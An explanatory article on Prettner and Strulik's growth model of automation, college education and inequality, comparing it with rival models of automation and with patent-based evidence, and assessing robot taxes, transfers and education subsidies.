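# Prettner and Strulik's model of automation, education and inequality, and its place in the economics of robots and AI

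## What Prettner and Strulik's model says

The economists Klaus Prettner and Holger Strulik built a mathematical model of an economy in which research produces machines that can do the work of people without a college degree. They wanted to know what happens to growth and inequality if research keeps producing machines that replace some workers. Prettner is professor of macroeconomics and digitalization at the Vienna University of Economics and Business (WU), according to WU's *Univ.Prof. MMag. Klaus Prettner*. Strulik works on economic growth, population and health, and has been a professor at Göttingen since 2012, according to the University of Göttingen's *Prof. Dr. Holger Strulik*.

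From the 1950s on, standard growth models treated new technology as something that makes workers in general more productive. In *The Lost Race Against the Machine*, Prettner and Strulik (2017) accept this as a fair description of industry up to the 1990s, and give Henry Ford's assembly line as an example. They think it poorly describes a modern car factory, where machines have largely replaced people. With their model, they try to put into equations some ideas from Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee's 2011 book *Race Against the Machine*.

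The model is an R&D-based growth model, in which growth comes from new technology that paid researchers develop. Technology in such models is endogenous, meaning that it results from people's choices within the model rather than being assumed. Prettner and Strulik made education endogenous too, so people consider what graduates earn when deciding whether to become graduates themselves.

### How machines enter production

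The model has high-skilled workers, who hold a college degree, and low-skilled workers, who do not. A machine is a substitute for a worker if it can do that worker's job, and a complement if it makes the worker more productive. Prettner and Strulik assume that machines are substitutes for low-skilled workers and complements to high-skilled ones. In the March 2017 paper, total output Y is

Y = Lc^(1−α) · (Ls^α + Σ xi^α)

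Here Lc is the number of high-skilled workers in production (managers and engineers), Ls is the number of low-skilled workers, and xi is the quantity of machines of type i. Σ adds up all the types invented so far. The exponent α, which is between 0 and 1, measures how strongly output responds to the kind of work inside the bracket, which either low-skilled workers or machines can do. Technological progress in this model consists only of researchers inventing new types of machine, each of which adds a term to the sum.

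Competing firms pay each worker what one more worker of that kind would add to output. The two wages follow from the equation:

high-skilled wage = (1−α) · Y / Lc

low-skilled wage = α · (Lc / Ls)^(1−α)

Every new type of machine raises output (Y), and so the high-skilled wage. The low-skilled wage depends only on how many workers of each kind there are, not on machines.

A small example shows the effect. It sets α at 0.5, assumes one unit each of high-skilled and low-skilled labour and one machine of each type, and ignores researchers. The labour share in the table is the part of national income that goes to workers; the rest goes to owners of capital.

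| Machine types | Output | Low-skilled wage | High-skilled wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 75% |
| 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 62.5% |
| 9 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 55% |

Output and the pay of a high-skilled worker both grow fivefold, while the pay of a low-skilled worker does not change. The skill premium, which is the ratio of high-skilled to low-skilled pay, therefore rises from 2 to 10.

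Prettner and Strulik call machines a "perfect substitute" for low-skilled labour, and call low-skilled workers the "absolute losers" of technological change. But their equation does not treat machines as perfect substitutes. If robots were perfect substitutes for workers, a firm could swap one for the other at a fixed rate, and each extra robot would push the worker's pay down. Neither happens in the equation, because low-skilled labour sits in the bracket as one more term of the same form as the others, as if it were another type of machine, and the types do not compete with one another.

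They took this feature from Paul Romer's 1990 paper *Endogenous Technological Change*, from which their model descends. In Romer's equation, an additional dollar's worth of trucks has no effect on the productivity of computers. Romer acknowledged that this simplification means new goods are never close substitutes for existing ones, which he called unrealistic because it rules out obsolescence. Prettner and Strulik therefore model machines making workers redundant with an equation in which goods never become obsolete.

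In later work Prettner used a different equation. Oleš, Prettner and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and the Wedge between Wages and Productivity*, put robots and routine workers in a single term and find that if the two are perfect substitutes, wages always fall as the number of robots rises. If the bracket in the example above is replaced with (Ls + machines)^α, the low-skilled wage falls from 0.35 with one machine to 0.25 with three and 0.16 with nine. The labour share is 75%, 62.5% and 55%, the same as before. So the labour share falls under either equation, but what happens to low-skilled pay depends on which one is used.

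Prettner and Strulik have some reason to accept a flat wage, since they want to explain the stagnation of low-skilled pay in the United States since the 1970s. Whether that pay stagnated or fell depends partly on which workers are counted. Lankisch, Prettner and Fürnkranz-Prskawetz (2019), in *How can robots affect wage inequality?*, present a related model of automation in which the real wages of low-skilled workers fall while output per person grows.

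### Who takes a degree, and who does research

People in the 2017 model live for three periods of about 25 years each. They study, then work and save, then retire on their savings. During the first period, everyone gets a basic education and decides whether to go to college.

That decision depends on ability, a, which Prettner and Strulik spread evenly across the population between 0 and 1. A degree costs a person the effort

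e = ψ/a − θ

where e is a fraction of the time available in youth, and ψ and θ are fixed numbers that describe how demanding college is. The lower the ability, the greater the effort, and near zero ability the effort grows without limit. Each person sets the leisure lost against the extra consumption that a graduate's wage would buy over the rest of life. When the skill premium rises, people who would have stayed out at the old premium now find college worth the trouble.

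But no pay gap can make a degree possible for someone who would need an effort of 1 or more, since an effort of 1 takes all of a person's time. This applies to everyone whose ability is below ψ/(1+θ). Because ability is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, ψ/(1+θ) is also the share of the population that never graduates.

(The paper's formula for the threshold at any given skill premium appears to contain a slip. Solving the authors' own condition gives the wage ratio raised to a power, where they print it multiplied by a constant. The mistake would affect how quickly people respond to the premium. It leaves the limit of ψ/(1+θ) as it is.)

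Graduates can work in production or in research, and only graduates can do research. The number of new machine types that researchers invent in a generation is

new types = δ · A^φ · (researchers)^λ

where A is the number of types that already exist. The parameter δ is the general productivity of research. φ measures how much earlier inventions help with later ones, and λ allows for researchers getting in each other's way: if λ is below 1, doubling their number less than doubles the inventions. Laboratories sell their designs to machine makers, who hold a patent for one generation and charge a price above cost while it lasts. Graduates move between laboratories and factories until both pay the same.

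Prettner and Strulik prove that if two economies differ only in their number of high-skilled workers, the one with more has more of them working in research. This creates a feedback loop in which new machines raise the skill premium, the higher premium draws more people into college, and more graduates mean more researchers, who invent more machines.

The loop slows for a while as people leave low-skilled work. Those who remain become scarcer relative to graduates, which raises the ratio Lc/Ls in their wage formula. Their pay rises a little, and the skill premium grows more slowly than it otherwise would. This effect ends once everybody who can graduate does so. The economy is then on a balanced growth path, the long-run state in which growth is steady and the division of workers between jobs no longer changes. From then on, high-skilled pay grows with the economy while low-skilled pay stands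 still, and the supply of graduates no longer rises to narrow the gap.

### What the authors predict

The model predicts that the share of graduates rises towards its ceiling, while the skill premium rises without limit. The labour share falls towards 1−α, because high-skilled workers in production always receive a fraction 1−α of output while low-skilled workers' share shrinks towards zero.

In the model, everyone saves the same fraction of their wage and no one inherits, so as graduates come to earn nearly all the wages, they also come to own nearly all the savings. Prettner and Strulik remark that wealth would become even more unequal if the poor saved a smaller fraction than the rich, as they would if they had to cover basic needs first.

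These predictions remained through the revisions. The abstracts of *Innovation, Automation, and Inequality* (Prettner and Strulik, 2019) and the journal article of the same title (Prettner and Strulik, 2020) both list a growing share of college graduates, greater inequality of income and wealth, and a declining labour share. The emphasis moved towards taxes and other policies.

Proposition 7 of the 2017 paper mistakenly says that the share of *high-skilled* workers converges to ψ/(1+θ). As Prettner and Strulik explain a few pages earlier, ψ/(1+θ) is the share left without a degree, and the share of graduates tends to 1 − ψ/(1+θ).

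Much of the future that the model predicts depends on the ability ceiling, which limits how many people ever graduate. In Prettner and Strulik's first set of parameter values from 2017, ψ is 0.8 and θ is 0.55, so about 52% of people never graduate. In the second set, ψ is 0.35 and θ is −0.38, and the share is about 56%. They chose the first pair, along with other parameters, so that about 30% of the population would hold a degree at the end of the 20th century. Matching that one figure does not determine the level at which the share of graduates will stop rising.

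The 2020 version more openly assumes its ceiling. Angelini, Niemann and Röser (2024) start from that version in *Fiscal policy and human capital in the race against the machine*. They report that ability in the model follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, like IQ scores, and that only the upper half of the population can obtain a degree. They put the actual share of college graduates in the United States at 34.7% in 2020. By any of these numbers, the period in which the supply of graduates has run out is still in the future.

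According to the same account, α is 0.80 in the 2020 version, while the 2017 paper uses 0.55 and 0.51. As Angelini and colleagues explain the figure, the quality-adjusted price of robots fell by 60% between 1993 and 2005 while the stock of robots grew by about 300%. Each 1% fall in price therefore went with about 5% more robots, which implies an α of 0.80 in a model of this form. With the production function above, the long-run labour share would then be 20% instead of 45% or 49%. Because revising one parameter can more than halve that share, its level is not a reliable forecast.

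### The two calibrations of 2017

Young people have to guess future wages, which depend on how many of them study, so nobody can solve the full model by hand. Prettner and Strulik instead calibrated it, choosing parameter values to match real data, and used a computer to trace the path of the economy. They did this twice in the March 2017 paper.

The first run starts in 1900, with a constant population, α at 0.55, and φ at 1, which lets growth continue indefinitely. Prettner and Strulik chose the remaining values so that, by the end of the 20th century, about 30% of people have degrees, about 2% go into research, and total factor productivity (TFP) grows by about 1.5% a year. Economists use TFP, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, as a measure of technology. In the model, it grows along with the number of machine types.

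In this run, growth speeds up at first as more graduates go into research, then levels off as researchers begin to crowd each other. Low-skilled wages end about 40% above their starting level, entirely because low-skilled workers become scarcer; the machines themselves don't raise their pay. Low-skilled workers together earn 7% less than at the start because there are fewer of them. High-skilled wages rise with TFP, generation after generation. People without degrees fall far behind graduates, but "absolute losers" is the wrong name for them because their wages still rise.

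In the first run, TFP growth keeps rising through the second half of the 20th century, when in reality it declined mildly. Prettner and Strulik admit this mismatch, which matters more in a study of automation than it might in other work. In February 2017 a *New York Times* editorial had argued that robots could not be killing the American dream, because if automation were accelerating, productivity and investment would be surging, and both had slowed. The economist Jared Bernstein made much the same argument that month.

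The second run fits the model to the United States from about 1950, with slowing TFP growth. The main change is that φ drops to 0.7. Past inventions still help researchers, but proportionally less and less, so if the population is constant, TFP growth eventually fades towards zero. It fades slowly enough that TFP still grows by 1% a year at the end of the 21st century. Prettner and Strulik say they do not endorse zero growth as a forecast and only want to see what a mild slowdown does.

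Inequality still increases. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and approaches 1 when one person has all of it, rises throughout, toward 0.57 (printed in the paper as "0.57 percent"). The investment rate falls slightly, as it did in the data. The share of graduates rises more slowly than it actually did, and Prettner and Strulik suggest that people may go to college for reasons other than pay.

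Prettner and Strulik reply to the editorial that automation raises inequality as long as TFP growth is positive, even if that growth is not rising. If researchers invent any new machines, the high-skilled wage goes up and the low-skilled wage does not.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks weak productivity growth shows that automation isn't causing inequality. It is a weaker answer to the *New York Times* and Bernstein, who wrote about automation *speeding up*. In the model, growth in machine types and growth in TFP go together, so if machine types began to multiply faster, productivity growth would rise too, which supports the critics' argument. The close match to the American Gini coefficient is not independent evidence, since the Gini was among the series that Prettner and Strulik set out to fit.

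### Faster growth and inequality: the contrast with Piketty

In the March 2017 paper, Prettner and Strulik claim that, other things equal, faster growth means more inequality. They contrast this with the French economist Thomas Piketty's argument in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014). As they present it, faster growth lowers the value of capital relative to yearly output, which reduces inequality.

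In Prettner and Strulik's model, the low-skilled wage is constant on the balanced growth path and the high-skilled wage grows at the rate of the economy, so the gap widens at that rate too. They illustrate this by raising δ, the productivity of research, from 1.6 to 2 in the first calibration. The economy then grew faster at every date, more people took degrees, and inequality rose faster. Capital also behaves in the opposite way to Piketty's account. As the economy moves towards the long run, machines do a growing share of the work that low-skilled people could do, and faster growth raises the ratio of capital to output.

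The phrase "other things equal" limits the claim to a comparison between two economies that differ only in how productive their researchers are. In the second calibration, growth slows while inequality rises, so anyone who plotted one against the other over time would mistakenly conclude that growth is good for equality.

A faster-growing economy reaches the same long-run Gini coefficient sooner. In the very long run, graduates receive practically all income, in equal parts, so the Gini equals the share of people who never graduate, ψ/(1+θ). This is where the 0.57 comes from, give or take rounding. Changing δ does not change that share.

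Prettner and Strulik disagree with Piketty less directly than they suggest. By their account, his argument depends on the amount of capital in the economy. Theirs is about the wages of people with and without degrees, in a model where all private wealth is saved from workers' own pay and the world market sets the interest rate. Growth could well narrow the gap between heirs and wage earners while widening the one between graduates and everyone else, and a model without heirs cannot show the combined effect.

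Prettner and Strulik seem to have become less keen on the comparison with Piketty. In the abstract of the March 2017 paper, they argue against "Piketty's famous claim". In the abstract of the version that Göttingen issued the same year, Prettner and Strulik (2017), *The lost race against the machine*, they argue against "conventional wisdom" instead. The 2019 and 2020 abstracts both omit the claim that faster growth promotes inequality.

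## How other theories of automation differ

In Prettner and Strulik's model, low-skilled workers, those without degrees, gain nothing directly from new machines. Earlier economists who studied technology and pay mostly expected these workers to gain, but less than graduates.

### Education against technology: the older view

Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz argue in *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008) that new technology keeps raising demand for educated workers while schools and colleges keep raising the supply. The pay gap between more and less educated workers depends on which grows faster. In Prettner and Strulik's summary, Goldin and Katz hold that America has lost this race because high-school completion has stagnated since the 1950s.

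The usual equation for the race is

skill premium = (Ah / Al)^((σ−1)/σ) · (Ll / Lh)^(1/σ)

Ah and Al measure the productivity that technology gives high-skilled and low-skilled workers, and Lh and Ll are the numbers of each. σ measures how easily employers can substitute one kind of worker for the other. If σ is 2, doubling Ah relative to Al raises the premium by about 41%, and doubling the number of graduates relative to other workers reverses the increase.

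Most estimates put σ above 1, in which case a rise in either Ah or Al raises low-skilled pay. The less educated therefore lose only relative to graduates, as Daron Acemoglu and David Autor have stressed. Prettner and Strulik cite them on this point to explain what is new in their own model. The two theories differ only in whether better technology raises low-skilled pay slowly or not at all, which is a smaller difference than the phrase "absolute losers" suggests.

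Some of the evidence fits both theories. Prettner and Strulik cite a 1998 paper by Eli Berman and colleagues, in which research and computers explain around 70% of the fall in production workers' share of the wage bill. That share would fall whether production workers' pay was growing slowly or not growing at all.

### Brynjolfsson and McAfee: race with the machines

In *Race Against the Machine*, an e-book published in October 2011, Brynjolfsson and McAfee, both at MIT, argue that America's incomes were flat and employment was falling because technology was improving too fast for people's skills and companies' ways of working to keep up. Many commentators at the time blamed stagnating technology instead.

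Their main evidence was that median income no longer rose with output. Brynjolfsson told MIT Technology Review that productivity was at record levels while median income was falling and there were fewer jobs, and called this "the great paradox of our era". The book also gives examples of computers doing things that people had recently thought impossible for a computer, such as driving a car. This evidence doesn't prove that computers caused incomes to stagnate, since trade and weaker unions could also keep a typical family's income from growing with national output.

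Brynjolfsson and McAfee are more pessimistic about total output than Prettner and Strulik. In a passage from the book that Econlib reprints, they suggest that technology favouring skilled workers could reduce output. High-skilled workers may use their extra income to save more or take more time off, while low-skilled workers lose their jobs and drop out of the labour force. In Prettner and Strulik's model, new machines always raise output.

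The book's advice is more hopeful. Brynjolfsson and McAfee want people to work with machines instead of competing against them, and they recommend better education and new ways of organising work. Their example is "freestyle" chess, in which players may use computers. Amateurs with ordinary computers and a good method of working with them have beaten grandmasters.

Prettner and Strulik formalise the book's ideas and also treat education as the way to escape the harm from automation. But some people in their model can never graduate, and so cannot work with the machines. Brynjolfsson and McAfee could answer that the chess amateurs did not need to be grandmasters to work well with a computer, and that people without degrees can also learn to do so. Prettner and Strulik rule this out by assuming that machines complement only graduates.

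### Acemoglu and Restrepo: old tasks and new ones

Acemoglu and Restrepo's *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018) uses a task-based model, in which people or machines do each of the many tasks that produce output. Researchers can automate an existing task or invent a new one that only people can do at first. New tasks replace the oldest ones, so the total number stays the same.

In a simple version where every task receives an equal share of spending,

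wage = share of tasks done by people × output per worker

Automation affects the two terms in opposite directions. It displaces workers from some tasks, which lowers the share, but it also makes production cheaper, which raises output per worker and, with it, demand for labour in the tasks people still do. If the saving is small, wages fall. New tasks bring workers back and raise the share again. The invented figures below illustrate this.

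| | Tasks done by people | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 100 | 70 |
| Automation with a small saving | 60% | 105 | 63 |
| Automation with a large saving | 60% | 130 | 78 |
| Small saving, followed by new tasks | 70% | 110 | 77 |

In this version the labour share equals the share of tasks done by people. It falls from 70% to 60% even when automation raises the wage.

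Automation can displace workers quickly. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) give the example of the American telephone company AT&T, which introduced mechanical switching city by city between 1920 and 1940. Employment of telephone operators in a city fell by 50 to 80% within a decade of the switch. Autor and colleagues point out that automation would push people into an ever narrower range of work if nothing created new tasks. Historically the range has widened, as farming, textiles and mining shrank while medicine, software and entertainment grew.

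The forces balance when researchers invent new tasks as fast as they automate old ones. In a research brief with the same title, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) explain why this might happen without anyone planning it. Automation raises productivity more than wages, so labour becomes cheap relative to what the economy produces. This makes it more profitable to invent tasks that use labour and less profitable to automate further tasks. A burst of automation therefore tends to correct itself, although they concede that this force may not be powerful enough.

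The balance also depends on the price of capital. If capital is cheap enough relative to labour in the long run, firms automate every task. Otherwise the economy settles on a balanced growth path with a steady labour share and rising wages. If automation research becomes permanently easier, the economy moves to a path with a lower labour share.

Acemoglu and Restrepo are less reassuring about inequality. In their version with two skill levels, high-skilled workers are better at new tasks, while low-skilled workers do more of the old ones that researchers automate. Faster automation and faster creation of new tasks both widen the pay gap for a time. The gap stops widening if tasks become standardised as they age, so that less-skilled people can take them over. Otherwise, the less educated can keep falling further behind even while workers as a whole receive a stable share of income.

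### Hémous and Olsen: automation that responds to wages

*The Rise of the Machines*, by Hémous and Olsen (working paper 2014, journal version 2022), starts from products instead of tasks. Horizontal innovation, the invention of new products, creates work for both high-skilled and low-skilled people. Once a product exists, its maker can pay for research to automate its production. Machines then replace low-skilled workers and make high-skilled ones more productive.

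A firm will pay for that research only if it saves enough in wages. As Hémous and Olsen describe it, the economy therefore passes through three phases:

1. Low-skilled labour is cheap, so firms automate little. Inequality and the labour share stay constant while new products push up everyone's pay.
2. Low-skilled wages have risen enough to make automation worthwhile. Firms invest in it, low-skilled pay grows more slowly or even falls, and the labour share declines.
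3. The share of automated products stabilises, because new products that still need people keep arriving. Low-skilled pay grows again, but more slowly than high-skilled pay.

A formula shows why the third phase is neither stagnation nor full recovery. If the workforce is constant, output grows at a rate g and machines are close enough substitutes for low-skilled workers, then in the long run

growth of low-skilled pay = g / (1 + β(s−1))

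Here β is the share of a product's cost that goes to low-skilled workers or the machines that replace them, and s measures how readily customers switch from one product to another. As low-skilled pay rises, products made by hand become more expensive relative to automated ones, so customers buy fewer of them. With β at 0.5 and s at 3, low-skilled pay grows half as fast as the economy. High-skilled pay grows as fast as the economy, so the skill premium still rises without limit.

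The theory is attractive because it explains several American trends together. Setty (2018), an economist at Tel Aviv University, listed them in a discussion of the paper: the college premium had risen by 31% since 1963 even as the relative supply of graduates grew, wages at the bottom had stagnated, and the labour share had declined. He noted that in explanations based on skilled workers adapting better to new technology, inequality typically rises only temporarily.

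But low-skilled pay is not guaranteed to recover in this model either. The recovery depends on machines and consumer goods being produced with the same technology. In an extension, Olsen and Hemous (2014) let productivity grow faster in making machines than in making consumer goods. Machines then keep getting cheaper, and low-skilled pay may fall permanently.

### What happens to low-skilled pay

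Several decades of flat pay for people without degrees would fit all three formal models of automation. In Prettner and Strulik's model, it would be a sign of the long run, in which that pay never grows again. In Hémous and Olsen's, it would be the second phase, with slow growth to follow. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's, it could be a period in which automation had outpaced the creation of new tasks.

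A fall in low-skilled pay would be harder to explain with Prettner and Strulik's model than with the other two. In their basic model, low-skilled pay falls only if graduates become scarcer relative to other workers, and graduates have instead become more common. In the other two models, automation itself can lower wages for a time. Renewed growth in low-skilled pay would not show which model is right while the share of graduates is still rising, because Prettner and Strulik also expect some growth during that period. The test would have to wait until that share had stopped rising.

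### Does research create only machines?

Researchers in Prettner and Strulik's model invent only machines that do low-skilled work. In the other two models, they also invent tasks or products that need people. In Prettner and Strulik's example of a car factory, researchers in their model design robots, while those in the other models design new car parts, which people make at first and firms may later automate the production of. Prettner and Strulik accept that real research plausibly does both, and defend their "less benign" version as closer to Brynjolfsson and McAfee.

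Patents give some idea of the mix. Mann and Püttmann (2023), in *Benign Effects of Automation*, examined the text of all 5 million US utility patents granted between 1976 and 2014. They counted a patent as automation if it described a device or program that carries out a process independently. They classified 560 patents by hand and used them to train an algorithm to classify the rest. The algorithm agreed with human judgement on 77% of a separate set of 199 patents.

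Automation patents rose from 23% of all patents in 1976 to 59% in 2014. This fits Prettner and Strulik's account, in which research turns towards automation, but the definition of an automation patent is very broad. It covers assembly robots and self-checkout tills, but also gaming machines and an information terminal for funeral homes, which replace few workers, if any. Many of the patents concern computing, and courts made software easier to patent during the period.

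Mann and Püttmann then matched patents to the industries likely to use them, and the industries to 722 local labour markets in the United States. Companies may automate in response to changes in local jobs, which would make it hard to tell cause from effect. To address this, Mann and Püttmann used automation patents from foreigners, governments and universities to predict those of American companies.

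Mann and Püttmann find that automation raised the share of people in work over five-year periods. All the gain came from services, and manufacturing workers did not benefit. Automation harmed workers where manufacturing jobs involved more repetitive tasks. Its overall effect also became less positive over time. Prettner and Strulik's model has only one industry and no new kinds of work, so it cannot easily explain the gain in service jobs. But Mann and Püttmann's main results are for sectors, so they do not show whether automation led to good jobs for people without degrees.

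In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) looked for new work directly by comparing editions of the US Census Bureau's index of about 30,000 job titles since 1940. The Bureau adds titles when people start writing them on its forms. "Technician, fingernail" was added in 2000 and "Solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018. They estimated that most current employment is in specialties that were not in the 1940 index.

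To find out where new job titles come from, they compared the text of patents issued between 1920 and 2018 with descriptions of occupations. They classified a patent as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produces, and as automation if it resembled the tasks the occupation's workers perform. A method of strengthening fingernails counts as augmentation for beauticians, and a machine for processing mail counts as automation for mail handlers.

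Occupations with more augmentation patents gained more new job titles, and their employment and total pay grew. Automation patents did not lead to new job titles, and they reduced employment. Occupations with many patents of one kind tended to have many of the other, which makes the contrast more convincing. To test whether the patents caused these changes, Autor and colleagues used breakthrough inventions from two decades earlier to predict later patents, and they found similar results.

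So research does create work for people, as both Acemoglu and Restrepo and Hémous and Olsen assume, but who gets that work has changed. Between 1940 and 1980, much of it was in middle-paid production and clerical jobs. Since 1980, it has been mostly in high-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. Production and clerical jobs had offered relatively well-paid careers to people who had not been to college but have since eroded, according to *The race between automation and new work*, Microeconomic Insights' summary of the study.

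Research contributed little even to the new low-paid service jobs. Autor and colleagues link them partly to changes in the age structure of the population, which raised demand for personal services. For people without degrees, the decades since 1980 therefore look more like Prettner and Strulik's model than earlier decades do. The service jobs are still a problem for the model, because Prettner and Strulik left out low-skilled work that is hard to automate. They said that including it would not change their main results, but that is doubtful if such work keeps growing, because rising demand for it could raise low-skilled pay.

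The later study by Autor and colleagues measures new work more precisely. The 2024 estimate assumes that if 5% of the titles in an occupation are new, 5% of its workers have new jobs. The 2026 study instead uses workers' own descriptions of their jobs, from the 1940 and 1950 censuses and from surveys between 2011 and 2023. In the recent period, 18% of American workers had jobs introduced since 1970, according to the Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work* (2026). This does not contradict the figure going back to 1940, which also counts jobs introduced before 1970.

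Younger and more educated people do a disproportionate share of new work, even within the same occupation and industry. New work also pays more than comparable older work, but this advantage shrinks as the work ages and more people learn it. Standardisation in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model would produce the same pattern. However, inequality stabilises in their model only if less educated people can take over ageing tasks, and the pay advantage could equally shrink because more graduates learn the work.

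### Do low wages slow automation?

In Hémous and Olsen's model, low wages slow automation because a firm has less to gain from replacing low-paid workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo rely on a similar effect. Prettner and Strulik's model has no such effect because, in its production equation, firms' demand for machines does not depend on low-skilled pay. Low pay can even speed up automation in their model by drawing more people into college and then into research.

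Hémous and Olsen tested their side of this with two colleagues in *Induced Automation* (Dechezleprêtre, Hémous and colleagues, 2021). They identified automation inventions from keywords in machinery patents. They then combined wage data from 41 countries with firms' patent histories, which show which countries matter to each firm, so that they could compare firms exposed to different changes in labour costs.

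The 2024 version of *Induced Automation* reports that a 1% rise in low-skilled wages leads to 2–5% more automation inventions. Changes in minimum wages and Germany's Hartz labour-market reforms had comparable effects. This is good evidence that the brake exists, and Prettner and Strulik's model would need changing to include it. It is less clear how much the brake protects workers, because the study measures the invention of machinery, and firms can keep installing existing machines.

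### Does the supply of graduates respond?

Prettner and Strulik say that rival models have a more complex account of production than theirs but a simpler account of households, in which people live forever and have fixed skills.

The contrast is a little unfair to Hémous and Olsen, who already report a version in which the supply of skills responds in the abstract of their 2014 working paper. They say this version can account for how the skill premium, the ratio of high-skilled to low-skilled workers and the labour share have changed in the United States since the 1960s. Prettner and Strulik's more distinctive addition is the ability ceiling.

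Until the economy reaches that ceiling, rising education can still offset technology's effect on the pay gap, as in Goldin and Katz's race between education and technology. A model with fixed skills leaves this period out, and probably exaggerates how fast the gap widens while people can still gain skills.

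## Policy findings, reception and later revisions

In their March 2017 paper, Prettner and Strulik were fairly relaxed about policy, writing that growth gives a society more to share and so makes it easier to compensate the people left behind. They were more pessimistic in the 2019 working paper, where they conclude that it is difficult to raise the incomes of low-skilled workers as long as education and technology are both endogenous. This holds whether the money comes from a progressive wage tax or from a robot tax, which is a tax on the use or purchase of machines that replace workers. In the 2020 journal article, they warn more generally that standard policy proposals can have unintended side effects on inequality, growth and welfare.

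### Why transfers and subsidies can backfire

In the 2017 model, taxing graduates and giving the money to people without degrees narrows the gap in take-home income. Some people then no longer find college worth the effort and join the low-skilled workforce instead. This lowers low-skilled pay, because that pay rises with the number of managers and engineers per low-skilled worker.

If graduates in production drop from 40% to 35% of the workforce and low-skilled workers rise from 60% to 65%, low-skilled pay falls by 10% when α is 0.5. A transfer worth less than that leaves low-skilled workers worse off. When α is 0.8, as in the 2020 version, the same shift lowers their pay by only 4%. Fewer graduates also means fewer researchers, which slows the growth of the graduate pay that the government taxes.

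In the 2019 paper, the one exception comes once the share of graduates has stopped changing. Redistribution then unambiguously benefits the poor, because transfers no longer draw anyone away from college. Graduates' pay has also grown so much by then that a low tax rate can fund large transfers. The model's pessimistic conclusion about redistribution therefore applies only to the decades when education is still expanding.

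In the 2017 equations, making machines more expensive with a robot tax does not raise low-skilled workers' pay directly, because the number of machines has no effect on it. The tax lowers graduates' pay, because they have fewer machines to work with. In the earlier example with nine types of machine, a graduate earns 5 and a low-skilled worker 0.5. If the price of machines before tax stays the same, a 25% tax leads firms to use 36% fewer of them. The graduate's pay drops to 4.1, the low-skilled worker still earns 0.5, and the government collects 0.72.

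This makes the case against a robot tax look stronger than it is. If machines and low-skilled workers were perfect substitutes, as in one version of Prettner's later work with Oleš, a robot tax would raise low-skilled pay even before the government spent any of the revenue.

The same example shows how an education subsidy can reduce education, as Prettner and Strulik found in 2019. If the government gives the whole 0.72 back to the graduate as a college subsidy, the graduate ends up with 4.82 instead of 5, which makes a degree less attractive. A tax that low-skilled workers also pay would instead move money from them to graduates. More people would then go to college, but those who could not would be paying for it.

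### Two routes to unemployment

In the basic model everyone works, however little they earn. The March 2017 paper adds unemployment by introducing welfare benefits. The government taxes all wages at a fixed rate and pays the revenue to low-skilled people without jobs. Revenue grows as graduates' wages keep growing, but low-skilled pay hardly moves, so the replacement rate (the benefit as a share of a low-skilled wage) rises.

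People differ in how much they dislike working. Prettner and Strulik measure this with a number ω, spread evenly between 0 and 1. A low-skilled person stops working if

ω ≥ −log(b / (1−τ)) · (1+β) / Ω

Here b is the replacement rate, τ the payroll tax, β the weight people give to consumption in old age, and Ω the value they place on leisure. With τ at 2% and Ω at 1, the model roughly matches a replacement rate of 52% and an unemployment rate of 8% in the early 21st century. By 2100 the replacement rate reaches 60%. According to the formula, with β at 0.37 as in the second calibration, the share of low-skilled people without work then rises from about 13% to 33%.

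That increase results from an unusual welfare policy, in which the government keeps the tax rate fixed and spends all the extra revenue on higher benefits. If it instead held the replacement rate at 52% and cut the tax, this kind of unemployment would not rise.

The starting point is also unrealistic. If 30% of workers are graduates and 8% are unemployed, a 2% tax can finance a 52% replacement rate only if graduates earn about five times as much as other workers. Angelini and colleagues put the American ratio at 1.86 in 2020. At that ratio, the same tax would finance a replacement rate of about 30%.

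In 2019 Prettner and Strulik used fair-wage concerns instead. In the theory George Akerlof and Janet Yellen developed in 1990, people who think their pay is unfair put in less effort, so firms pay more than is necessary to fill their vacancies, and therefore hire fewer people. If low-skilled workers judge fairness partly by what graduates earn, automation raises the wage they consider fair without making them more productive.

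The resulting unemployment is involuntary, so cutting benefits would not fix it. It could also be large. In the 2017 wage equation, if firms must pay 10% more than the market wage and the number of graduates in production stays the same, low-skilled employment falls by 17% when α is 0.5 and by 38% when α is 0.8.

### When is a robot tax worth having?

In the 2020 model, people either have a degree or do not. Angelini and colleagues revised it so that public spending also improves the quality of education. Spending on schools makes everybody more productive, while spending on colleges helps only graduates.

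A tax now has two opposing effects on inequality. Revenue spent on transfers reduces inequality, while revenue spent on education increases it, because graduates benefit from both schools and colleges. In a version calibrated to the United States, a higher tax on wages raises both output and inequality, and a higher robot tax lowers both. Moderate increases in both taxes together can raise output and reduce inequality. If the quality of education did not respond to spending, raising both taxes would always lower output.

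The best policy in this version first cuts the robot tax from its current level, which Angelini and colleagues put at about 5%, because cheaper machines encourage research. It also raises the tax on wages from 28%. Later, as the skill premium widens, the government raises the robot tax again and lowers the tax on wages. The robot tax provides about 9% of revenue in 2045 and 28% in the long run. But in Prettner and Strulik's own model, Angelini and colleagues find that the best robot tax is generally zero or very close to it, because the tax harms growth.

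However, this schedule depends on who pays for college. The main version assumes that the government pays for all of it. In the United States, private spending on higher education averaged 1.54 times public spending between 2000 and 2019, compared with 0.17 times in Germany. When Angelini and colleagues add private spending at the American level, the best robot tax drops to zero. At the German level, the original schedule hardly changes. They argue that graduates who have not paid for their own education can repay some of the cost through a tax on the machines that raise their pay. The advice to cut the robot tax and later raise it therefore suits Germany better than the United States, whose data they used to calibrate the model. It would apply to the United States only if the government gave enough extra weight to the welfare of low-skilled people.

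They also agree with Prettner and Strulik that it matters how an education subsidy is funded. Subsidies funded by a robot tax nearly always reduce welfare, while those funded by a wage tax can increase it if spending on schools also rises. Subsidies work best when they go only to people who would otherwise not have gone to college. Raising the wage tax by 11.9 percentage points to fund such a subsidy increases output in 2045 by 2.8% and reduces inequality by 5.1%. A real government would struggle to identify these people, and without targeting, the best subsidy reduces output by 1.5%.

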